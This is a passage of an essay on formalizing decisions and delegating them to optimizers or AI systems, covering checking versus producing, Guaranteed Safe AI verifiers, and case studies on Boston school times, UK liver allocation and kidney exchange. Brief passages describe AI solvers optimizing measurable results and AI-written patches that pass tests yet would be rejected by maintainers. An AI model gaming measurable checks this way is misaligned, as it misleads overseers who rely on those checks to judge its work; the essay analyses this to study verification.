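*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) disputes the claim that checking a plan is generally easier than making one, which some people hope makes these difficulties less serious than they seem. Wentworth argues that this is the main reason his expectations about AI differ from Paul Christiano's, although several readers thought he had misdescribed Christiano's view. He believes that if he closely studied any of the things in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to remove. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate AI safety research to AI systems to get work with the same kind of flaws.

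His critics replied that he had changed their claim that checking is easier than producing into a claim that checking is easy. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against the original claim only if the buyer could build a better refrigerator more easily than he could notice the flaws. One commenter pointed out that he can tell whether a chair is comfortable but can't make one.

Wentworth answered with the example of a badly placed screen, which gives people a sore neck hours later without their knowing why. He said buyers can easily get the properties that are easy to check, but those don't usually include everything that matters. For a dangerous AI system, one essential property that nobody can check is enough to cause a disaster.

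The discussion then turned to whether such problems belong to NP. For example, a shopper might want the refrigerator that is best by her own long-term values. She can't write a test for this, even with a perfect simulation of herself to consult, because neither what she says nor what she buys matches those values exactly. A proof wouldn't help either, since she couldn't tell whether its assumptions about her values were correct.

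Another reader objected to calling this a problem outside NP, because that implies it is only very hard to compute. Counting all the settings that satisfy a 3-SAT problem is almost certainly outside NP, but anyone can describe a slow way to do it, which is to try every setting and count the ones that work. Nobody can describe even a slow way to find the shopper's best refrigerator. If she could write a quick function that scored each refrigerator correctly, she could score every one in the shop and buy the winner. Until somebody writes that function, choosing the best refrigerator isn't a formal problem.

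The council can probably check a closure plan's budget faster than it could write the plan, so delegation is useful. That advantage is enough when people can send back bad work or replace a bad purchase, but it is much less reassuring when a flaw stays hidden for years and nobody can undo the choice. In the discussion, an engineer with 45 years' experience mentioned zeppelins and supersonic airliners, whose problems became clear only after people had built them. If the council closes the hospital, the staff will find other jobs, and reopening it may be impossible.

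The shopper also has an easier problem than the council. She only has to find out what she wants, whereas the council has to find out what its residents want and then deal with the fact that they want different things.

### The case for formalizing anyway

Decision analysis, which Ronald Howard named in 1966, is the practice of writing such choices down in roughly the form of V(a). The best argument for it is that the council has to choose, and its choice implies a trade-off even if nobody writes it down. If the council spends $20 million a year to keep a hospital that prevents two deaths a year, it is paying $10 million per death prevented. It may also be refusing $1 million for a road crossing that would prevent one. Members who saw the two figures together might want to change one of the decisions.

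Writing the decision down can also show which disagreements matter. Suppose closing the hospital saves $20 million a year and causes d extra deaths a year, after subtracting the deaths that larger surgical teams at the main hospital would prevent. One council member would spend up to $5 million to prevent a death, and another up to $12 million. The first favours closing if 5d < 20, or d < 4. The second favours closing if 12d < 20, or d below about 1.7. Their disagreement therefore affects the choice only if d is between about 1.7 and 4.

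If d is 1, both members want to close the hospital, and if d is 6, both want to keep it open. Their disagreement about values changes the answer only when d is between 1.7 and 4. If the best forecasts of d all fall between 5 and 8, they can stop arguing about the price of a life. Rittel and Webber's objections don't refute the calculation, because it is useful even if it describes only part of the problem.

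The calculation does leave out who bears the harm. Most of the extra deaths would be on the east side, while the whole city would share the savings. An analyst can account for this by giving harms on the east side more weight. If they count double, both limits fall by half, to 2 and about 0.8, but the analyst can't calculate whether they should count double.

Adding up separate scores also requires a condition that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Roughly, how people trade any two considerations against each other must not depend on the level of the rest. The condition might fail here, because residents may accept a longer ambulance ride to save money only if the main hospital has free beds. Analysts can then use more complicated formulas, but they have to ask people many more questions.

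### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose formalizing much more than a single council decision. They want powerful AI systems to have a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs would affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the model.

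The specification only has to separate acceptable results from unacceptable ones, so nobody has to rank the acceptable ones or prove that a plan is the best. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing for a higher score, unlike the website in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" sorts possible specifications into levels from 0 to 7. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. Level 6 covers comprehensive properties that take great effort to write by hand, and level 7 would include everything that people might want in any situation. For a self-driving car, the paper suggests a "rulebook" of formal rules in which some rules take priority over others. For an AI system that plans interventions in the climate, the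 specification is to keep the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy. That specification is still in ordinary English, and it doesn't cover how to treat a country that would lose rainfall under the plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge most of the difficulties. They call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases, and they warn that measurable substitutes for it are subject to Goodhart's law. They say society should ideally set the acceptable risks by collective deliberation. This is a sensible way to deal with disagreement, but it leaves the hardest part of the specification to a process they don't describe.

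Their treatment of uncertain predictions is more developed. A model can allow for a range of behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do, and the verifier can check that the specification holds throughout that range. For the hospital, the council could ask for a proof that there will be enough beds however patients divide among the remaining clinics and wards. The range has to include what really happens, but it can be much wider.

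A more cautious check can lead to more false rejections. A co-author's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of screening DNA orders for dangerous viruses. A screen could avoid simulating a whole human body by rejecting any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

A guarantee can also account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that the verifier has proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a hospital model with a 1% chance of going wrong each month, the guaranteed probability of safety over five years is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The city's actual chance might be much higher, but the proof guarantees only 55%.

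Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such models will be good enough for the most serious threats. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly thinks, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the framework just moves the problem to the accuracy of the model, and he would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

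Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Part of Dickson's criticism addresses stronger claims than theirs. He argues that predicting a virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body for years, but some of their proposals are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens.

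The reply to critics recommends the approach only for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Only part of the hospital decision meets this standard. A model could cover ambulances and beds, which depend on the average behaviour of thousands of people. It would be much less reliable at predicting whether three senior surgeons would resign, which could matter just as much.

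The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director, Dalrymple, cancelled a planned strand of machine-learning research in 2025 because, as he wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the abilities he had meant to fund. The £18 million set aside for that strand went to tools for writing and checking formal models, according to *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) by his successor, Ammann. The programme had also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

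The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. He chose this area because AI has made defending against attacks more urgent and because results come quickly, so the choice isn't evidence that broader specifications have failed. But people also mostly agree about what they want from cybersecurity, just as they agree that image libraries shouldn't crash.

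Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Her list of the programme's open problems includes finding out what people want and combining their preferences when they differ. She wants specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". For the hospital, someone would first have to decide whether the affected public includes the farmer outside the city limits.

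## Public decisions handed to an optimizer

The hospital closure is invented, but public bodies have already written several real decisions as formal problems and had computers solve them. People reacted very differently to the results for school start times, donated livers and kidney swaps, and the differences were rarely due to bad computation.

### School start times in Boston

Boston's public schools start at different times so that they can share buses. Suppose a high school and two elementary schools each need ten buses. If all three start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses, but if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, ten can serve all three. Teenagers tend to learn better when school starts later, so the district wanted to move its high schools out of the early slots. Unless the city pays for more buses, an elementary school has to start early instead.

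With 125 schools and three slots there are 3¹²⁵ possible schedules, about 4 × 10⁵⁹. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the method they developed at MIT to search them. They first wrote a program that plans bus routes under constraints such as the number of seats on a bus. They then used it to estimate how much each pair of schools would cost in buses at each pair of start times. In simplified form, choosing the times t₁, ..., t₁₂₅ means minimizing

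Σ c(i, j, tᵢ, tⱼ) + Σ d(i, tᵢ),

where the first sum adds the estimated bus costs over all pairs of schools and the second adds penalties for single schools, such as a high school that starts before 8. The program improves a schedule by changing a few schools at a time, so it finds good schedules without proving that any is the best. The size of each penalty sets the trade-off between money, sleep and everything else, and people have to choose it.

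The new schedule was a large improvement by the district's own measures. The share of students in grades 7 to 12 who started at 8 a.m. or later would rise from 27% to more than 94%, according to the Associated Press (2017). The schedule would also remove a racial gap in early starts. GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports that 10% of white elementary students started before 8 under the old schedule, compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino students. The figure would be just under half for every group under the new one. The Boston School Committee approved the plan unanimously on 6 December 2017.

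The plan changed the times of 105 of the 125 schools, or 84%. Some younger children would have started at 7:15 and gone home at 1:15, according to Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the plan moved the time by two hours or more at 17 elementary schools, and that nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against it. Parents said they would have to pay for more after-school care or give up work. One father told WBUR that the district had its approach "backwards" because it announced the policy before listening to families. Families could ask to transfer to another school, but the district did not offer to rerun the program to change one school's time.

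On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan. In a letter quoted in Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), he wrote that it had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

In the letter, Chang comes close to admitting that the specification left out something families valued. Parents arrange jobs and childcare around a school's hours, so a two-hour change disrupts their lives even if the new time would have suited them just as well from the start. The second sum could easily include a penalty that grows with the number of minutes a school's start time moves. But a penalty large enough to matter would have left more high schools with early starts or required more buses, so someone would still have had to decide how much disruption to young families was acceptable for the sake of teenagers'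 sleep.

Another explanation is that an organized minority blocked a fairer plan. When Chang explained that the old schedule favoured white children, he was speaking to a mostly white group of parents. Teenagers who would have slept longer had less reason to come to a meeting than parents whose mornings were about to change. But the Boston NAACP, a civil rights group, said the changes would disproportionately harm families of color, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*. The parents' group QUEST circulated a statement calling the decision "not racially equitable".

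The district's figures suggest how both sides could claim fairness. The plan would have closed the gap between groups by giving every group more early starts. The share of Black elementary students starting before 8 would have risen from 31% to nearly half. If an early start is a burden, the plan would have made them more equal but worse off, especially where parents couldn't change their shifts or pay for care. The district had found no link between the time changes and race or income, but counting whose start times would change doesn't measure how hard the change would be for them.

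The disruption that the optimizer left out explains the protest better than the organized minority does, because different groups objected to it. Nobody polled all the families, though, so it isn't clear what most of them wanted. Withdrawing the new times also left the old gap in place. Chang said the existing times still contained "institutional inequities", according to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*.

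The bus routes caused much less trouble. K-12 Dive reports that the MIT team kept working on them after the district shelved the new start times. Bertsimas and colleagues put the savings at $5 million a year, with 50 fewer buses and no loss of service quality. A route has to collect every child and reach the school before the bell. The district could save this money without changing any school's hours.

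### The British liver score

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in Britain, began ranking most adults waiting for a liver by a *Transplant Benefit Score*. Before that, it offered each liver to a transplant centre in the donor's area, and the centre chose a patient mainly by need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims for the change: to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

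The score combines two statistical models, which Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, built from past patients' records. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long the same patient would survive after a transplant. Ranking patients by the waiting-list model alone would favour whoever is closest to death, while ranking them by the transplant model alone would favour whoever would do best afterwards. The score is the difference between the two predictions over five years:

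benefit = ∫₀⁵ [T(t) − W(t)] dt,

where T(t) is the probability that the patient is alive t years after receiving this liver, and W(t) is the probability that the patient is alive after t years without one. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

Several rules limit the score's role. Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, and doctors can decline a liver that doesn't suit their patient. About one liver in ten, chosen at random, goes to a separate list for people with unusual conditions. The score applies only to livers from donors who died from loss of brain function. When a donor's heart has stopped, transplant centres still choose the recipient, and these livers account for about a quarter of the transplants since 2018.

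The scheme's effect on deaths is hard to judge. Before it began, 10 to 11% of newly listed adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives yearly figures between 6% and 12% since then, but the pandemic and the supply of livers also affected these figures.

The main complaint came from younger patients. They had always waited longer than older patients, and the gap widened after 2018, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes a 2024 modelling study in which Antony Attia and colleagues found that predicted benefit rises with age. Some older patients whose disease was too mild to qualify for the waiting list would have scored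 higher than many severely ill younger patients.

The five-year limit is a large part of the reason. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, while a 65-year-old can expect 2 years without and 4.1 with. The older patient gains 2.1 years and the younger one 1.1, so the liver goes to the older patient. Suppose also that over their whole lives the transplant would give the younger patient 24 extra years and the older one nine. The score leaves out almost all of those years because it covers only the first five.

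Age also affects the two predictions directly. Older patients are more likely to die while they wait, which raises their score, and more likely to die after a transplant, which lowers it. The score is based on the difference between the two predictions, so it can rise with age only if the first effect is larger. Most patients of any age are still alive five years after a successful operation, which limits the second effect.

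The designers chose five years because they lacked longer follow-up data, according to PSC Support. This was a reasonable choice for a statistician, but it changed the question from who would gain the most life to who would gain the most life within five years. That part of the problem is a specification error, because the service's stated aim was to gain more years of life, and it did not intend to ignore most of the years a young patient might gain.

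Another part is disagreement about what the allocation of livers should achieve. After the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups, because the scheme shifted livers from younger patients to older ones who had been more likely to die. Someone who thinks the first duty is to prevent imminent deaths can defend this result. A score that counted the benefit over a patient's whole lifetime would reverse much of it, and older patients could then complain that they were being left to die because they had fewer years ahead.

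The score also leaves out quality of life. One patient in the joint statement waited more than three years and became too ill to work or do much besides sleep on the sofa. Another had an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. A condition can ruin someone's life without making death likely within five years, and relieving that condition adds nothing to the score.

NHS Blood and Transplant revised the score several times. It changed the score to correct an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer, updated the statistical estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 stopped giving any weight to whether a patient was already in hospital. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, had meanwhile called for more transparency about how the score worked.

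A formal review went further. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft from September 2025, reports that the review's main recommendations were to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, include quality of life in a score based on need, simplify the calculation and let patients appeal. The review also found that adjustments agreed by the service's advisers had gone unimplemented for more than five years. By contrast, when an untested software change in September 2019 altered which patients appeared in the ranking, the service removed the change after eight days. Everyone could agree that the software change was a mistake, but correcting the specification required agreement on a replacement.

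In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who had published the criticisms, would lead putting it into practice. The change will take time, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes the benefit score as the rule for livers from brain-dead donors.

### Kidney exchange

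A living person can donate one kidney, but many patients have a willing donor whose kidney their body would reject. In a *kidney exchange*, these patient-donor pairs swap kidneys. If donor A's kidney suits patient B and donor B's suits patient A, both patients can have a transplant. Longer cycles work the same way, and a donor with no paired patient can start a chain.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, set out the standard formal version. Each possible cycle or chain c gets a variable x(c), which is 1 if the exchange uses it and 0 if not. The program maximizes the total value of the chosen cycles and chains, on the condition that

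Σ x(c) ≤ 1 for every pair v, adding over all c that contain v.

In the simplest version every transplant has a value of 1, so the program looks for the largest possible number of transplants.

The hard constraints are easy to state because they come from medicine and from how the exchange works. Each kidney has to be compatible with its recipient. No donor can give two kidneys, which the condition on v ensures. Cycles can include only a few pairs, usually two to four, because all the operations have to happen at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney. A hospital can check each of these conditions for any proposed set of swaps.

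Finding the largest set of transplants is NP-hard once cycles of three are allowed, but solvers work well enough that kidney exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use them. If a solver misses a larger set, some patients wait longer than necessary, but the transplants it found are still good.

Several solutions often give the same number of transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others, but not with both. Existing programs may choose between the two swaps arbitrarily, or use weights that a committee has set. Freedman and colleagues tested whether the public's judgments could break such ties.

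The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most common answer for what the policy ought to consider, with 80 mentions, while 10 mentions said it ought not to be considered. However, the question had used age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, was second, and general health was third. The researchers used these three characteristics to create eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had no other major illness or had skin cancer in remission.

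Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs of these patients and chose who in each pair should get a single kidney. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of her comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer won 6%. Drinking and past cancer together outweighed age, since a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56% and a 30-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer won 44%.

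To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues gave each type of patient a score p such that the probability of choosing i over j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). The most popular type got a score of 1 and the next 0.236, which predicts that people choose the first over the second about 81% of the time. The ratio of roughly four to one means only that most people would make the same choice, not that they think the first patient's life is worth four times as much.

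The researchers therefore gave the scores a limited role. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. It then solves the problem again, requiring at least Q transplants, and picks the solution with the highest total score. Nobody in the survey had said whether two preferred patients should come before three others, so the program never reduces the number of transplants to favor preferred patients.

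In 20 simulations of five years each, the standard program and the one with the public's weights both matched about 62% of pairs. But under the public's weights, the most popular type of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually had enough possible swaps.

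When the researchers replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the results barely changed. This makes the method less sensitive to errors in the scores, but the order still has to be right, and people disagree about it. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) preserves some of that disagreement by drawing the weights from the range of views people hold instead of using one average.

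Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants may not represent the public, the two ages they tested are too few, and few participants would have known the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They want patients, donors and surgeons to help set the weights for a real exchange.

### Why kidney exchange caused less dispute

A better kidney-matching program can produce more transplants, which nearly everyone wants. A better liver score mainly changes who gets a liver and adds few or no transplants, because the supply depends on how many people donate. Its objective is therefore entirely about the most disputed question, who should get a liver. Boston's school district had both kinds of problem. Better bus routes saved money that the district could use for anything, but each late start time given to a high school left fewer for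 elementary schools.

What people stand to lose also matters. A patient who doesn't find a match in a kidney exchange keeps the same donor and can try again. In Boston, families at 105 schools would have lost the school hours they had arranged their lives around, and they knew exactly what they were losing.

The kidney program's main measure, the number of transplants, is also easy to check. Nobody can observe how much a liver benefits a particular patient, because the benefit is the difference between her outcomes with and without the transplant, and one of those is always a prediction. Statisticians can test the two models on groups of patients, but a patient who loses a place in the ranking can't find out whether her own score was right.

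Kidney exchange may have drawn few objections partly because patients can't easily see how it ranks them. Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in real exchanges as often opaque and set ad hoc by a committee. Counting every transplant equally is a moral choice, and so is giving preference to the young, which could nearly halve a disfavoured patient's chances relative to a favoured one's. If exchanges published such weights, patients might object as strongly as Boston's parents did.

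Even so, the kidney program counts whole transplants, so many solutions tie, and people can use those arguments to choose among them without losing any transplants. The liver score is continuous, so two patients almost never tie, and a predicted advantage of a few days can determine who gets the liver even when the prediction's margin of error is much larger.

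## How delegation reduces a decision to its checkable parts

Boston's school district and Britain's transplant service each wrote down an objective that left something out. A decision can also narrow without anyone writing a faulty objective, because people rely on the answers they can check. In this *narrowing*, the considerations that can't be checked lose weight or drop out of the decision.

Suppose the governors of a school have to hire a head teacher. Exam results are mediocre, the staff have split into two camps that barely speak, and parents are moving their children elsewhere. The governors want someone who can deal with all of this. They have 40 applicants and an AI system to help them, and they accept from it only claims that they can check against records. Their decision can narrow in four ways:

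- The governors hand over only the questions with checkable answers.
- They restate other questions until those have checkable answers too.
- Everyone involved puts their effort into whatever the governors check.
- The governors come to value what they check instead of what they first wanted.

### Delegating only the checkable questions

The AI system can establish each applicant's qualifications, years of service and exam results at their last school, but not whether they could get two hostile camps to work together, so the governors keep that question for the interviews. They have time to interview only six of the 40 applicants, and they choose the six whose schools made the largest exam gains. They therefore use their own judgment only after eliminating the other 34 on their records. If skill with staff is unrelated to exam gains, the applicant who is best with staff has a 15% chance of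 getting an interview.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect much of the economy to divide along similar lines. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. In their view, machines used to take over routine work and will now take over measurable work, however skilled it is. They note that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

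That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can be quickly satisfied with an output without verifying it. Murray's article about the theory for managers, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, includes summaries among the outputs that people can check quickly. A reader can see in seconds that a summary is clear and plausible, but she has to read the original to find out whether it is accurate. Catalini and colleagues also expect competition to push firms into using AI where nobody can afford to verify the results. If they are right, people will delegate checkable work first but won't limit themselves to it.

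*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) provides data that partly test the theory. The researchers compared the wording of about 888,000 "skill files", which are instructions people have written for AI agents to carry out particular jobs, with nearly 18,000 descriptions of tasks in American occupations. Programmers and management analysts scored high, meaning their tasks resembled the skill files, while roofers and oral surgeons scored low. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.56 with an index of how easily AI could learn each occupation's tasks through reinforcement learning, but only 0.26 with a measure of how much people in each occupation already used Anthropic's Claude.

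The learning index is only a rough substitute for checkability. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, built it from eight scores, only one of which measures how the work can be verified. The eight mostly rise and fall together, so the effect of verification is hard to isolate. The index also gives zero to any task that needs a body, 43.9% of the total, so some of the 0.56 may reflect only that software can't do physical work.

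Lee and colleagues' results on pay are more suggestive. Better-paid occupations scored higher among those that usually require a bachelor's degree or less. They scored lower among those that require at least a master's, even after allowing for what AI tools could do. Lee and colleagues suggest that senior professionals may have more freedom to decide when to write their methods down, which wouldn't support the theory, or that better-paid work requiring a master's may be hard to specify in advance, which would support it.

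Other evidence is less favourable. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) found that people used AI most for generating ideas and least for predictable tasks with set procedures. A set procedure is usually easier to check than an idea, although people can quickly reject ideas they dislike. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) tested a related prediction, that AI would reduce employment most in jobs that consist of producing work rather than judging it. Among white-collar occupations, employment in those jobs did grow more slowly, but it had done so in every period since 2012, and the trend did not change after 2022.

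These studies show fairly well that people delegate tasks AI can do, but none of them separates whether AI can do a task from whether people can check the result. A better test would compare tasks that AI does equally well and see whether people delegate more of the ones that are quick to verify.

### Restating the question

The governors want to ask the AI system which applicant could reunite the staff, but no record contains the answer. So they ask whose last school lost the fewest teachers. The system names a man whose school lost 4% of its teachers a year and supplies the personnel records to prove it.

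The answer is correct, but teachers may have stayed because there was no other school within fifty miles. Another applicant may be the person the governors need, despite her terrible turnover figure. She took over a school as divided as this one and repaired it, and several of the worst troublemakers left in her first year.

This is much like a misformalization in mathematics, but a mathematician who translates a conjecture into Lean knows she is translating and can compare the two versions. In a meeting, "unites the staff" may become "keeps the staff", then "low turnover", then "turnover below 8% for three years". Each change is small, and the governors may never go back to the original wording.

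Restating a question can also improve it. A governor who has to define "good with staff" may realise that he meant "agrees with me". AI can make more considerations usable. Catalini and colleagues argue that it extends measurement by turning unstructured material into data. For example, a model could read every inspection report on the applicants' schools and list what teachers said about the head. Those comments are closer to the original question than turnover is. But the governors can't check the model's reading against a single figure in a record, so they have to read some of the reports themselves or trust the model.

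### Where the effort goes

Whoever gets the job will soon learn which results the governors look at. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the standard economic model of how people respond to this. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure performance well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

Here is a small version of the model. The new head works 50 hours a week, which she divides between exam results, which the governors can measure, and looking after the staff, which they can't. She gets some satisfaction from both. An hour on exams is worth £10 to her, however many she has done. Her first hours with the staff are worth about £35 each, but the value falls by £1 with every hour she adds. If the governors also pay a bonus of £b for each hour's worth of exam improvement, she spends time with the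 staff until

35 − t = 10 + b, so t = 25 − b.

Suppose also that the school needs both kinds of work, so its benefit is the product of the hours spent on each.

| Bonus per hour of exam work | Hours on exams | Hours on staff | Benefit to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 25 | 25 | 625 |
| £5 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| £15 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| £25 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The hours she spends with the staff are the ones she is still willing to work unpaid, and each increase in the bonus reduces them. The governors' records show exam work doubling, but the best bonus in this example is zero.

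Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how courteous or careful he is. If the unmeasured work is essential and competes with punctuality for his attention, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing early. More generally, they conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it. The opposite can happen when one task makes the other easier. If a head who works on exams with her teachers also gets to know them better, a bonus for exams may lead her to do more of both.

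Parts of the model carry over to an AI solver. It has limited computing time, and developers often train it by rewarding results that they can measure. Any care it takes over results they can't measure comes from habits it acquired elsewhere in training, which correspond to the head's unpaid hours. METR's comparison is consistent with this, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

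Other parts don't apply to AI systems. The head earns her bonus for this year's work, but a finished model gains nothing from a particular answer, so rewards affect it through its earlier training. Extra effort may also be so little burden to an AI system that it can do both tasks thoroughly. Most importantly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, a fixed wage, is not available. It works for the head because she will divide her time as the governors ask if she has no reason to prefer exams. The equivalent for a solver would be to accept its answers whether or not they passed the check, which someone who doesn't trust the solver can't do.

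The model may describe the governors better than it describes the AI system, because their own attention is scarce. Gan gives a simple formula for how much of a growing volume of work gets checked. If machines can do a share m of the checking, and people have time for only a fraction f of what remains, then the share that someone or something checks is

m + (1 − m)f.

If machines do 20% of the checking (m = 0.2) and people have time for half of the rest (f = 0.5), 60% of the checking gets done. If AI doubles the volume of work and people have no more time, f falls to 0.25 and the share that gets done falls to 40%. Machines' share of the completed checking rises from a third to a half, although nobody decided to rely on them more.

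ICLR, a large machine learning conference, may be an example. Gan found that it has kept up about four reviews per paper since 2021, but since 2022 the reviews have become shorter and the reviewers less confident. The number of reviews, which is easy to count, has held up. The decline in length and confidence could have other causes, such as less experienced reviewers.

Workers may check less without being lazy. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who rationally choose how much to delegate and how carefully to check. In their model, a tiny difference in how well two workers can verify results may lead to very different behaviour, and some workers delegate more than is good for their institution, even when AI makes the task more likely to succeed.

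### What the governors come to value

The governors may still give the measured considerations more weight than they intended, even if they avoid all of this by interviewing a broad range of applicants, keeping the question about uniting the staff in its original form, and discussing it at length.

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one, 2,000 participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the company, and the other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Some participants saw the chances of advancing, of staying, or both in words, with a key explaining that "almost certain", for example, meant 95%, so everyone had the same information.

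| Qualities shown as numbers | Participants who chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |

When only one quality was shown as a number, people were more likely to choose whoever was better on it. Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*. It also occurred when money was at stake. Participants hired a real person to answer trivia questions for them, after seeing each candidate's scores in a mathematics game and a game about angles. When the mathematics score was a number and the angles score was a bar on a chart, 66.5% chose the better mathematician, compared with 54.5% when the formats were reversed. The mathematics score was the better guide to trivia performance, so participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less.

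People seem to favor the numerical quality because numbers are easy to compare. The preference disappeared when the equivalent but awkward 51/68 and 23/92 replaced 75/100 and 25/100. It doesn't seem to depend on what people consider important. In a follow-up about restaurants, 72.4% of participants called cost the more important consideration when cost was the number, and 76.4% still chose cost when travel time was the number.

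A governor comparing "turnover 4%" with "seemed to listen well" might make the same mistake. But the experiments held the quality of the information constant, and in a real appointment it varies. A turnover figure from personnel records may well be more reliable than an impression from a 40-minute interview, in which case it deserves more weight. None of the experiments involved AI or compared a proven claim with an unproven one.

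In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a more lasting change. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still unformed values meets a simplified version of them, often a metric, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adjusted to their situation. Nguyen describes a couple who bought Fitbits, which count steps, and then refused to go to the opera on a European holiday with a friend because it didn't involve enough steps.

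A person can use a metric without value capture if she stays in control of it. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim at a daily number of steps, ask after a few months whether she does, and change the target if she doesn't. Nguyen also describes a subtler case, *application capture*, in which people still describe their values in the old words but apply them using the metric. In ten years the governors may still say they want a head who unites the staff, but use the turnover figure to judge whether the current one does.

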